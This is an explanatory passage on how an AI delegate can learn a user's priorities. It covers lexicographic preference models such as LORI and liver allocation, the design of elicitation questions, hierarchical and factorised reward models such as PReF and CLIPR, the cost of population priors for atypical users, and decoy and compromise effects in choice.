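These undecided cases matter for the loop of three points. With a consistency of 1, as in their example, the formula gives (−0.6, 2) a probability of 0.48 and (0, 0) a probability of 0.42, leaving about 0.1 undecided. The preferred point has a majority only if it gets at least about a fifth of the undecided cases, as it does when ties are split evenly.

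LORI fits this model by maximum likelihood. The person running it chooses the number of objectives and their general form, such as a weighted sum of the recorded features. The algorithm then estimates the weights inside each objective and the thresholds together. Which objective comes first does not have to be specified in advance, because any combination of features can take that position. Unlike with the logit model, the search can end at a peak of the likelihood that is not the highest one.

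A model usually needs only a few objectives, because a lower-ranked objective matters only when the options are about equal on all the higher-ranked ones. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a person with ten ranked objectives and fitted models with one to ten. The prediction error fell most when they added the second and third objectives, and did not fall further after the seventh.

### Simulated cancer treatment

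Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on a simulated chemotherapy problem, in which treatment shrinks the tumour but lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep the average count above five, and they cared about tumour size only after that. The researchers generated 1,000 courses of treatment and 1,000 choices between pairs of them, fitted LORI with two objectives, and tested it on another 1,000 choices.

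LORI predicted 92.4% of the new choices correctly. An earlier method called T-REX, which fits a single reward function with the logit model, predicted 89.1%. The researchers also used each fitted model to train a treatment policy. The simulated experts preferred LORI's policy to the original treatment 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for T-REX's policy. The best possible policy would have reached 75.1%.

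LORI had two advantages in this test. The experts' choices came from LORI's own formula, so the correct model was among those it could fit. Its objectives could also level off at a maximum, which suits a goal like keeping the count above five, while the function in T-REX was a plain weighted sum. Part of the 3.3-percentage-point difference may therefore come from this flexibility rather than the strict ranking. LORI's accuracy also varied more between the five repetitions, by about 2.7 points compared with 0.6 for T-REX.

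In another version of the simulation, the experts traded off the two objectives at a constant rate. T-REX then predicted 97.0% of the choices and LORI 96.9%. LORI's extra objective and thresholds barely reduced accuracy when they were unnecessary, at least with 1,000 choices to learn from.

### Liver allocation in the United States

The second study used real decisions about who receives a donated liver. The recipient may not be the patient who would gain the most from it. Hüyük and colleagues analyzed records of 3,942 livers and 4,070 patients on the US waiting list in 2019. They treated each allocation as a preference for the chosen patient over every other patient waiting for that liver, which gave 2,450,718 comparisons. They estimated each patient's *need* from how long the patient would survive without a transplant (fewer days means greater need), and *benefit* as the number of days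 the liver would add.

T-REX fitted a constant exchange rate, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI instead fitted these two objectives, with thresholds of 0.8944 and 1.8830:

higher-ranked objective = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need

lower-ranked objective = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need

The higher-ranked objective depends almost entirely on need, and dividing its threshold by 0.0139 gives about 64 days. If one patient's need exceeds another's by more than this, the difference is more likely than not to count as significant under the model. When the needs are closer, benefit has more influence on the choice, and a difference in benefit reaches its threshold at about 34 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a need difference of more than 65 days.

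Here, "outweigh" means making the other patient the more likely choice. Suppose one patient's need is 100 days greater, but the liver would give the other patient 500 more days of life. The patient with the greater benefit gets the liver with probability 0.95 under the single function and 0.39 under LORI. The priority in the fitted LORI model is therefore far from absolute, but the two models' predictions differ sharply in such cases. Comparing how well they predict the actual choices in these cases would be a direct test, but Hüyük and colleagues do not report this comparison for the liver data.

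They do point out that their result matches how the system works. Livers go first to patients with a high MELD score, which measures how sick a patient is but not how much they would benefit from a transplant. Clinicians can then refuse an offer and wait for a liver that would suit their patient better. This makes a priority on need plausible, but it also means the record combines an official rule with the judgments of many clinicians. The ranking describes the behaviour of the whole system, and possibly none of the people involved would endorse it.

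### Strict priority or a steep exchange rate

The liver study does not establish that need has strict priority. Even in LORI's higher-ranked objective, benefit keeps a small weight. If the rounded numbers are taken literally, about 1,500 extra days of benefit would bring a need difference of 75 days back within the threshold. A single valuation could also produce a similar pattern if each additional day of benefit counted for less than the one before. The comparison with T-REX does not rule this out, because T-REX used a weighted sum, which cannot represent diminishing value.

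The same ambiguity affects any record without extreme menus. *Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) studied three travel surveys with 278, 879 and 1,105 respondents. Some respondents always chose the trip that was best on one feature, such as travel time. They might have had a strict priority, or simplified a tiring task by looking at only one feature. They might also have been willing to trade at a rate the surveys never offered, because the surveys usually varied each feature by only 25% around the respondent's normal trip.

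For example, suppose a survey offers fares between €1.50 and €2.50, and trips that differ by at least five minutes. The slower trip saves at most €1, so anyone who values time at more than €12 an hour will always choose the faster trip and give the same answers as someone who puts time strictly first.

Killi and colleagues conclude that steep exchange rates and narrow ranges mainly explain why some respondents always chose by one feature. Most of these respondents had said that the difference between the feature's highest and lowest levels was very important to them. People with higher incomes and longer journeys were also more likely to always choose the faster trip, as one would expect if they were willing to pay more to save time. This evidence is indirect, and Killi and colleagues do not rule out that some people were simplifying. Earlier studies that they cite tested this more directly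 by offering such respondents greater compensation, which could lead more of them to trade.

The distinction matters to a delegate only when the options fall outside the usual range. If the traveller has always taken nonstop flights at up to $200 extra, the delegate can keep booking them at those prices. But one day the only nonstop flight might cost $3,000 when a flight with one connection costs $400. The earlier bookings are equally consistent with a strict priority for nonstop flights and with a willingness to pay $250 to avoid a connection, but only the strict priority would justify the $3,000 flight.

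Kohli and Jedidi's study of laptop preferences shows that the number of people who appear to have strict priorities can depend heavily on which models a researcher compares. They asked 69 business students to rate 16 laptops that differed in price, memory, brand, processor and hard drive. For 23 students, a weighted sum with a separate value for each level of a feature fitted best. They assigned the other 46 to a lexicographic rule, but only 14 to a standard ranking of the features. Most of the others ignored some differences, for example by treating Dell and Compaq as equally good. A few ranked individual levels instead of whole features. Such a student might look first for a Dell, then at the price, and only then prefer Compaq to an unknown brand.

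The two thirds of students in the lexicographic group may still have been willing to trade one feature for another. Kohli and Jedidi chose a lexicographic rule whenever the weighted sum did not fit significantly better, and a difference is hard to detect with only 16 ratings. On laptops left out of the fitting, the lexicographic rules and the weighted sums were almost equally accurate for these students, ordering about 89% of pairs correctly. Kohli and Jedidi also note that the order of the features depends on the range on offer. If some laptops were absurdly expensive, a buyer who normally looks at the brand first might begin by rejecting those.

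### Learning the order of known features

LORI must infer both the objectives and the person's ranking of them. The problem is simpler if the delegate already has a list of features and only has to learn their order. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, study this simpler problem for features with two values, such as whether a flight is nonstop. They start from a psychological model in which people judge which of two cities is larger by checking one clue at a time, such as whether each city is a state capital, and stopping at the first clue on which the cities differ.

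A simple algorithm can build the order of priorities from the top down. Suppose a traveller chose a nonstop afternoon flight over a morning flight with a connection, and on another day chose a nonstop morning flight over a nonstop afternoon one. Departure time cannot come first, because the traveller gave up a morning departure the first time. Neither choice went against having fewer connections, so the algorithm puts the number of connections at the top and sets aside the first choice, which that priority explains. Departure time explains the second choice and comes next. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this procedure always finds an order that fits every choice, if one exists.

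A single careless booking can mean that no order fits all of the user's choices. The delegate would then look for the order with the fewest contradictions. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the fewest contradictions. With only five features, though, a booking delegate can try all 120 possible orders.

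Approximate methods can also do well. At each step, Kohli and Jedidi add the feature that leaves the fewest contradictions. In their tests on simulated choices, the agreement between the true and estimated orders averaged 0.97 (1 is a perfect match) when they reversed 5% of the choices at random, and 0.85 when they reversed 20%. Ranking the features by the size of ordinary fitted weights worked less well. For the 28 students who ranked features but ignored some differences, the order from this method had a correlation of 0.65 with their rankings of the laptops, compared with 0.88 for the order from the step-by-step method.

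Knowing the order of the user's priorities can save a delegate effort when it has to investigate the options. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) analyses how many noisy measurements are needed to find the better of two options. Suppose one option is better by 0.1 on the last objective and by 1 on every other. A delegate with a strict ranking needs to establish only that this option is better on the top objective, which takes a hundredth of the measurements needed to confirm that it is better on all of them. The saving assumes that the delegate has the right order.

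People do not always consider features in the same order for every option. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) describes a buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. When she compares laptops, colour matters more than the type of DVD drive because she will be seen with the laptop in meetings, but the drive matters more when she compares desktops. The paper represents such preferences as a tree, in which the value of one feature determines which feature comes next. *Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* extends this by letting the learned trees treat several features as one, so that a buyer can rank combinations of brand and price in a single step.

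Most of these methods need a record of the options the person turned down, but a booking history may list only the flights they took. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) studies this case. The learner looks for a tree that ranks the person's past choices as high as possible among all the options.

The added flexibility makes trees much harder to learn. Booth and colleagues calculate how many comparisons a learner must ask for in the worst case if the person never makes an error. With ten two-valued features, if the learner already knows which value of each the person prefers, it needs about 22 comparisons to learn a fixed order and about 750 to learn an order that can depend on the values of higher-ranked features.

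## Learning from few choices

A traveller who books six flights a year would take 33 years to make the 200 bookings in the earlier example, and those bookings only narrowed the value of an hour to between about $44 and $56. A delegate that has to start sooner can pick informative pairs of flights and ask the traveller to choose one from each pair. It can also start from what it knows about other travellers.

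### Halving the possible weights

The traveller's two real bookings show that they value an hour at between $37.50 and $60. If the delegate asks whether they would pay $195 to save four hours, the break-even rate is $48.75, the middle of the interval, so either answer rules out half of it. If the delegate keeps asking at the middle of what remains, five error-free answers reduce the width of the interval from $22.50 to about 70 cents. A question with a break-even rate outside the interval adds no information. The traveller would refuse to pay $250 to save four hours at any rate in the interval, so the delegate already knows the answer. Many ordinary bookings are just as uninformative, because airlines do not set fares to measure how much a traveller values an hour.

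Each further objective adds another exchange rate. Narrowing five rates by the same factor would take 25 error-free answers to yes-or-no questions. Better questions can't reduce that number, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities.

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) extends the halving to several weights at once. The method is for online market research, where the software has to pick the next question in a moment. With two unknown weights, every possible pair is a point on a plane, and the points that fit the answers so far form a region with straight edges. Each question divides this region with a line, and the answer shows which side the person's weights are on. The method looks for a line through the centre, so that both answers are about equally likely. The line should also cross the region's longest axis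 at a right angle, because otherwise the region becomes long and thin, with one combination of weights known precisely and another hardly at all.

Suppose the delegate also knows that the traveller would pay between nothing and $200 to avoid a connection. If the flights on a typical menu differ by four hours, the uncertainty about what the traveller would pay to save that time is 4 × $22.50 = $90, less than the $200 for the connection. The delegate should therefore ask about connections next.

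The method is vulnerable to mistakes because a wrong answer removes the part of the region that contains the true value. If the traveller answers wrongly one time in ten, the chance of at least one mistake in five answers is 41%. If a traveller whose true rate is $50 mistakenly turns down the $195 offer, the delegate's estimate can never rise above $48.75, even if every later answer is correct. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) report that the 2004 method improved accuracy when people made few errors, but not when they made many. Their revised version, in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, accounts for errors when selecting questions.

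A delegate can avoid ruling out the truth by keeping a posterior over all the rates, but it then learns less from each answer. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 53% as much information as a reliable one. The delegate therefore needs nine or ten answers on average instead of the five, and about 47 instead of the 25.

### Expected information gain

To compare questions when the answers are unreliable, the delegate needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

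H = −(*p*₁ × log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ × log₂ *p*₂ + …)

It is measured in bits. An answer that could equally well be yes or no has an entropy of one bit, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of zero. The *expected information gain* of a question *q* with answer *A* is

IG(*q*) = H(*A*) − E[H(*A* | *w*)]

The first term is the delegate's uncertainty about what the traveller will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the delegate knew the weights *w*, averaged over the posterior. It measures how unsure the traveller is about the answer. The difference is also how much the delegate can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights.

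*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that this formula favours questions whose answers the delegate cannot predict but the person can easily give. Suppose the delegate thinks that an hour is worth either $40 or $57.50 to the traveller, with equal probability, and assumes a choice consistency of 0.02 per dollar. Four possible questions then compare as follows, in bits:

| Question | Delegate's uncertainty | Traveller's uncertainty | Information gain |
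|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two identical flights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pay $50 to save 4 hours? | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Pay $195 to save 4 hours? | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Pay $487.50 to save 10 hours? | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A delegate that chose questions only by how unpredictable the answers were would be as likely to ask about the identical flights as about the last pair. The last two questions have the same break-even rate, but the ten-hour one is almost five times as informative. If the traveller values an hour at $57.50, the faster flight is worth $87.50 more to them in the ten-hour question and only $35 more in the four-hour one, so they are less likely to pick the wrong flight in the ten-hour question.

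A 95% interval $10 wide takes about 96 four-hour questions or about 15 ten-hour ones, given the same consistency and questions that are all near the traveller's true rate. The calculation assumes that people are as consistent about hundreds of dollars as about tens, which may not be true.

Experiments with people support the preference for easy questions. In robotics, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a relative of the region-cutting method in 2017. Their method, volume removal, picks questions by how much of the region the answer is likely to remove. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares it with information gain. Each participant watched a robot or a simulated system move in different ways and answered 30 questions about which movement they preferred, 15 from each method. Information gain learned people's preferences faster. In simulations,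 it also led to fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions, which may be one reason.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a system that learns how a user wants a chatbot to reply by asking the user to choose between two replies. It picks the pair for which its prediction could be furthest off, given the weights that are still plausible. In practice, this means varying the combination of features that earlier questions have tested least. With 15 questions chosen this way, the system did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random. Language models supplied many or all of the answers in these tests, so the reduction in questions could be different with real users.

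### Questions that matter for the next booking

The most informative question can be useless for the decision at hand. Suppose the delegate considers every rate between $37.50 and $60 an hour equally likely, and must choose between two flights, one of which costs $114 more and saves two hours. The break-even rate is $57 an hour. The expected rate is $48.75, so the delegate would book the slower flight. Asking whether the traveller would pay $48.75, the midpoint, to save an hour would halve the interval. But even a yes would only raise the expected rate to about $54, and the delegate would still book the slower flight.

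It would do better to ask whether the traveller would pay $114 to save two hours. The chance that they say yes is 13%. In that case their expected rate is $58.50, and the faster flight is worth $3 more to them than the slower one. Before asking, the delegate can therefore expect to gain about 40 cents from the question. This is its *expected value of information*:

EVOI(*q*) = expected value of the best decision after the answer − expected value of the best decision now

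Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use this quantity to choose questions. Their method asks the question with the highest value of information at each step, and stops when the expected loss from acting on the information gathered so far falls below a set threshold. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, includes a cost for each question, so the system may skip a question worth 40 cents if asking it costs more than that.

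Boutilier also shows that looking only one question ahead can be a mistake. In his example, six outcomes are arranged in a ring and a person strongly prefers two neighbouring ones, but the system does not know which two. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. A seventh, safe decision is worth about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system learns that the person likes outcome 1, the other preferred outcome could be on either side of it. The best risky decision is then worth 0.725, so the system would still choose the safe one.

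No single answer changes the decision, so a system that looks one step ahead assigns no value to any question and takes the safe option. But two or three questions would identify both favourites and lead to a decision worth about 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, they are clearly worth asking.

To find such sequences, Boutilier treats the whole conversation as one planning problem, in which the system judges each question by what it could ask or do afterwards. This is hard to compute, so his program used a rough approximation, and the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

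A delegate that will make many bookings has another reason to look further ahead, because the midpoint question may help with the next ten decisions even though it doesn't help with the $114 one. Value of information is the better way to choose questions when the delegate knows which menus are coming, but information gain is a reasonable substitute when it doesn't.

### Asking for reasons

A choice between two flights provides at most one bit of information, however well the delegate picks the flights. The traveller can provide more by explaining the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered in a choice and treat any feature people don't mention as irrelevant to that choice.

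Suppose the traveller chooses an 8-hour nonstop flight for $550 over a 12-hour flight with two connections for $400, and says that only price and time mattered. The delegate can then add an imaginary choice to the record, in which the 8-hour flight has two connections and the 12-hour flight is nonstop, but the traveller still prefers the 8-hour flight. This separates travel time from the number of connections, which always change together in the real bookings.

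Peng and colleagues tested the idea on a flight-booking task with eight features, including price, airline and the number of stops. They simulated the choices, but people wrote the descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. Their method reached accurate weights after fewer comparisons than one that learned from the choices alone. In a separate study, 36 people chose between mushrooms. Those who also explained their choices did not take significantly longer or report more frustration than those who only chose.

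The researchers had assigned preferences to both groups, so participants knew exactly which features mattered. A traveller may be less reliable about their own reasons, and will have no settled answer to some questions.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask about circumstances in a similar way. They show the user two scenes and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as its distance from a stove. That distance matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold. With simulated users, a robot that had learned these effects separately then needed a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy. The saving came only after 100 initial questions, which the alternative methods also needed. One person's answers to those questions may not work for everyone, because in a study with 12 participants, people differed in how circumstances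 affected their preferences.

### Borrowing from other people

If most travellers value an hour at around $50, a new traveller probably does too. A *hierarchical model* expresses this by assuming that each person's weights come from a distribution over the whole population. That distribution is the delegate's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the weights before seeing any of the new person's choices. Toubia, Hauser and Simester describe hierarchical Bayes, the version market researchers use, which estimates the population's distribution and each person's weights together. Researchers need something like it because they can rarely ask one person enough questions to estimate that person's weights from those answers alone.

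Suppose that travellers' rates follow a bell curve with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $10. If the traveller's own bookings suggest a rate of *x*, with a standard error of *s*, the hierarchical estimate is approximately

estimate = (1 − *k*) × 50 + *k* × *x*, where *k* = 10² / (10² + *s*²)

The 200 bookings in the earlier example gave a standard error of about $3. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of bookings, so 18 similar bookings would give about $10. The delegate would then put equal weight on the traveller's own record and on the population average. Across all travellers, its typical error would fall from $10 to about $7. Without the prior, it would need about twice as many bookings to be this accurate. With 200 bookings, *k* is 0.92, so the population average has little effect.

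Other patterns in people's preferences can be more useful than the average. For example, travellers who pay for speed may also tend to pay for legroom and flexible tickets. A delegate that has learned this pattern can infer a traveller's preferences about all three from a few choices about one. A *factorised reward model* finds such patterns in the data and describes each person as a mixture of a few learned types.

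In the system that Shenfeld and colleagues built, called PReF, the value of a chatbot's reply *y* to a prompt *x* for user *i* is

*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *λ*ᵢ₁ × *φ*₁(*x*, *y*) + *λ*ᵢ₂ × *φ*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Each *φ* is a base reward, a way of scoring replies that is the same for all users, and each *λ* is the weight of that base reward for this user. PReF learns the base rewards from a large table of many users' choices between pairs of replies. For a new user, it keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the *λ*s, using the logit model. If two base rewards are enough, the delegate has to learn only two numbers about a new traveller, instead of one for each feature of a flight.

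The base rewards need not correspond to any objective a person would recognise. Mixing them together and adjusting every user's *λ*s to compensate gives the same predictions, so the data cannot determine a unique set. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main dimensions they had found, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal". With more base rewards, the model can describe people more precisely, but there are more *λ*s to estimate for each person. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement.

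In simulations, after five answers from a new user, PReF predicted that user's choices better than a single model for everyone did. It needed about 25 times less data than a separate model for each user. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested it with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices, from which PReF learned their preferences, and then chose 15 times between an ordinary GPT-4o reply and a version adapted to them. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%). The base rewards came entirely from simulated users, so the volunteers evidently shared some of the simulated patterns.

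GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might leave less room for improvement. But the method does not depend on GPT-4o, and others have developed the approach. *LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, also breaks preferences down into a few shared components. The paper reports that its method made better predictions for people outside its training data than the methods it was tested against, and that it continued to work well as the number of users grew.

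### A language model as a prior

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people like, so it can choose for a user it has no information about. Its guess about what the user wants works like a prior, but nobody has written that prior down. The model's developers cannot look up what value it assigns to an hour of the user's time, or how much evidence would change the guess.

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) use a language model to learn about a user through conversation. Their system, CLIPR, starts with 10 or 11 examples of the requests it will face, such as "Bring me a drink", along with the options for each but not the right answers. It looks for differences between the options that the user has not yet discussed and asks about them, for example whether the user likes drinks hot or cold.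 After at most ten questions, it turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", which it uses to make decisions.

The user then accepts or corrects each decision. When accuracy drops unusually far below its previous average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they would have done at least as well as the old rules on the decisions since its last check. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this safeguard with a simulated user who gave deliberately misleading answers, and CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 changes it proposed.

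The questions are meant to come from the examples rather than from the model's assumptions about people. But applying the rules still requires the model's general knowledge. If a user says they prefer healthy snacks, the model already has the information that an apple is healthier than a chocolate bar, while a logit model would have to learn this from choices.

The main experiments used three collections of tasks: AmbiK (requests to a kitchen robot), Housekeep (where to put household objects), and Mobile Manipulation (which drink or snack to fetch). Another language model played the user, following a fixed list of preferences. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred option, averaged over four language models. GATE also asks questions but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules, and CIPHER learns from the user's corrections.

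| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| GATE | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER (better of two versions) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

The first row shows how accurate the models' unaided guesses are. The Housekeep result of 28% is surprisingly low, because the simulated user's preferred place for each kind of object was the one that human annotators had most often marked as acceptable. Each question offered eight places, two to five of which were acceptable. A model that recognised the acceptable places and picked one at random would be right at least 20% of the time, so 28% suggests that the models knew little about which place most people would prefer.

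CLIPR also did well with real people. Thirty participants answered up to five questions each, and the researchers tested the methods on 55 kitchen decisions. On the 14 decisions that resembled the examples, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On the 41 less familiar ones, CLIPR and GATE were almost equal, at 87.3% and 85.3%. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

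Part of CLIPR's advantage over GATE may come from the extra questions it could ask when its accuracy dropped. With a simulated user and up to 15 turns of conversation, GATE got all 14 familiar decisions right, while CLIPR averaged 94.6%. Written rules have other benefits, since the user can read them and many worked about as well when the researchers gave them to a different language model.

The larger problem for a booking delegate is that these tasks do not involve exchange rates. The rule "Prefer healthier options" is enough to choose between an apple and a chocolate bar, but "Prefer faster flights" does not specify how much more the user would pay to save an hour. CLIPR would have to ask about such amounts before its rules could be used to choose a flight, and Hyk and Saisubramanian did not test this.

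### The traveller who is not average

Using other people's choices to estimate a person's priorities reduces the average error, but it makes the estimates less accurate for some people. Suppose a traveller values an hour at $80, in the population with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $10. Only about one person in 740 values an hour that highly. After 18 bookings that correctly point to $80, the hierarchical model weights those bookings and the population average equally, and estimates $65. If the traveller could then save two hours for $140, the delegate would book the slower flight, although the time is worth $160 to them. The estimate would rise to about $72 after 50 bookings and $77 after 200.

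For this traveller, the typical error after 18 bookings is about $16 with the prior and $10 without it. The prior makes estimates more accurate for the 92% of people whose rate is within about $17 of the average, and less accurate for the other 8%. A company that measured only average accuracy would see an improvement. That 8% would get worse estimates on every objective where they are unusual, and they may include the people who most need a delegate that understands them, such as a traveller for whom changing planes is painful.

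The assumed distribution of priorities across the population matters too. Suppose half of all travellers value an hour at $30 and the other half at $70. A model with a single rate for everyone might estimate about $50, which is wrong for all of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same failure in chatbots. If one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, a shared model scores both kinds about equally and satisfies neither user. In the travel example, a prior with peaks at $30 and $70 would avoid this, and a few choices would usually show which group a new traveller belongs to.

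Factorised models can make errors that more data does not correct. For example, if everyone in the training data who pays for speed also pays for legroom, the model may combine the two into one base reward, in which extra legroom counts as much as two hours saved. A tall retiree might pay $100 for legroom but only $5 to save an hour. If the model gives the base reward enough weight to explain the legroom choices, it values an hour at $50 and overpays for fast flights. If it lowers the weight, it stops booking the legroom. The retiree's choices would keep contradicting the model's predictions, but no weight on the base reward fits them.

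This is harder to detect with a language model. CLIPR's rules cover what the user mentioned and what the examples included, and the model fills in the rest with its own assumptions. The experiments with simulated users could not show what harm this might do, because those users had no preferences beyond the ones on their list. When CLIPR asked about anything else, they replied that they didn't mind.

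The prior also affects which questions a delegate asks. If the delegate expects rates near $50 an hour, questions at about that rate seem the most informative. The traveller with the $80 rate would accept nearly all of these offers, and each acceptance would show little more than that their rate is probably above $50. A question further from the average can identify such a person much sooner. If the delegate asks whether they would pay $700 to save ten hours, a traveller with a rate of $80 says yes with probability 0.88, and one with a rate of $50 says yes with probability 0.02. A single yes therefore raises the delegate's odds for a rate of $80 over a rate of $50 from about 1 to 100 to about 1 to 2.

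## Priorities that change with the options and the situation

The methods described so far estimate one set of weights per person. But people's choices also depend on the other options available and on the circumstances. Either can produce a record of choices that no single set of weights fits, and a delegate should treat the two differently. A traveller who paid more for a faster flight because they had a meeting that afternoon would probably want the delegate to copy that choice. They would probably not want it copied if they paid more only because an overpriced third flight made the fast one look reasonable.

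### Decoys and compromises

A *context effect* is a change in someone's preference between two options caused by the other options or the situation. The most studied example comes from Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film, and television sets. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a third beer that cost $1.80 and was rated 40. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, because the first costs the same and is better. The researchers called the third beer the decoy and the first beer the target.

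The students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 2 points for the lotteries to 16 for the television sets. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. This is now called the *attraction effect*. It was weaker among students who chose both with and without the decoys. When 93 students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% when the decoy was present. Some may have repeated their earlier answers.

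The reason for this effect is less clear. The decoy with a rating of 40 widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which may make the expensive beer's 20-point advantage look smaller. But decoys that widened the range further did not have a larger effect, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Huber and colleagues also suggest that people save effort by relying on the easy comparison between the target and the decoy.

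Itamar Simonson reported the *compromise effect* in 1989. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) describes it as the tendency for people to choose an option more often when a new option makes it the middle one. This can happen even when none of the options is bad. If a traveller is choosing between a 12-hour flight for $400 and a 10-hour flight for $470, adding an 8-hour flight for $550 would make the 10-hour flight more attractive compared with the 12-hour one. Someone who is unsure whether price or time matters more may find the middle flight the easiest to justify. A delegate could infer a precise exchange rate between price and time from this choice, even though the traveller chose the middle flight because they didn't have one.

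Attempts to find the attraction effect outside such simple tables have had mixed results. In an experiment Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, 36% of participants chose a Cross pen over $6, and 46% did when a less attractive pen was also available. *The Limits of Attraction* points out that people shopping for a television look at the picture instead of reading a score for it. The paper counts only five studies that found the effect with less stylised options, including two by Simonson and Tversky, and reports that attempts to replicate them all failed. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, likewise conclude that the effect is robust when numbers describe the options but rare otherwise.

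Booking sites describe flights with numbers, so a delegate's records are a likely place to find the effect of dominated options on choices. But Huber and colleagues tested menus of at most three options with two features each, and expected people to notice a dominated option less easily on longer menus. A flight search can return dozens of results, so the effect may be weaker there.

Suppose a traveller is willing half the time to pay $150 more for an 8-hour flight than for a 12-hour one, which implies a rate of $37.50 an hour. A decoy next to the faster flight, such as another 8-hour flight that costs $50 more, might raise that share to 59%. With a choice consistency of 0.02 per dollar, the delegate would then estimate about $42 an hour. A decoy next to the slower flight would lower the estimate to about $33. These errors matter for close decisions, but a change of situation can have a much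 larger effect.

### Good reasons to look at the rest of the menu

A person's preference between two options can sensibly change when other options are added or removed. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing has reversed for a good reason. Sen argued that choices alone can't show whether someone is being inconsistent, because that depends on what the person is trying to do. People can also learn something from the options they are given. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

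Huber and colleagues cite a similar case from Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley (1974), in which a diner never orders the most expensive dish. Adding an even more expensive dish can make the diner order the one they had avoided. A traveller might follow the same rule because their employer questions anyone who books the most expensive flight. They would choose a 12-hour flight for $400 over an 8-hour flight for $550, but switch to the $550 flight if an 8-hour flight for $700 were added. The $700 flight takes as long as the $550 one and costs more, so a delegate that records only price and time could not distinguish this switch from the attraction effect.

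If the delegate knows about the employer, it can describe this traveller with fixed weights by adding an objective that is 1 for the most expensive flight on the menu and 0 for the others. But a choice is not reasonable just because such an objective can describe it. The delegate could fit the beer drinkers in the same way, by adding an objective for whether an option has a decoy next to it.

### How the odds depend on the menu

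The logit model cannot represent any of this while each option has a fixed value. The denominator of the logit formula is the same for every option on a menu, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

P(*x*) / P(*y*) = exp(*β* × (value of *x* − value of *y*))

The other options do not appear in this formula. Because of this property, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a delegate can learn from one menu and apply the result to another. In the experiment with the cars, the odds in favour of the first car were 0.79 to 1 without a decoy and at least 1.94 to 1 with one, so no pair of fixed values fits both results.

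The odds can also change while the person's priorities stay the same. Suppose a traveller chooses the faster of two flights half the time, and the airline adds an almost identical fast flight that leaves ten minutes later. The logit model predicts that each of the three flights will get a third of the choices. More plausibly, the traveller still takes the slower flight half the time and divides the other half between the two fast ones. The odds of choosing the original fast flight over the slower one have then fallen from 1:1 to 1:2, although the traveller values time as much as before.

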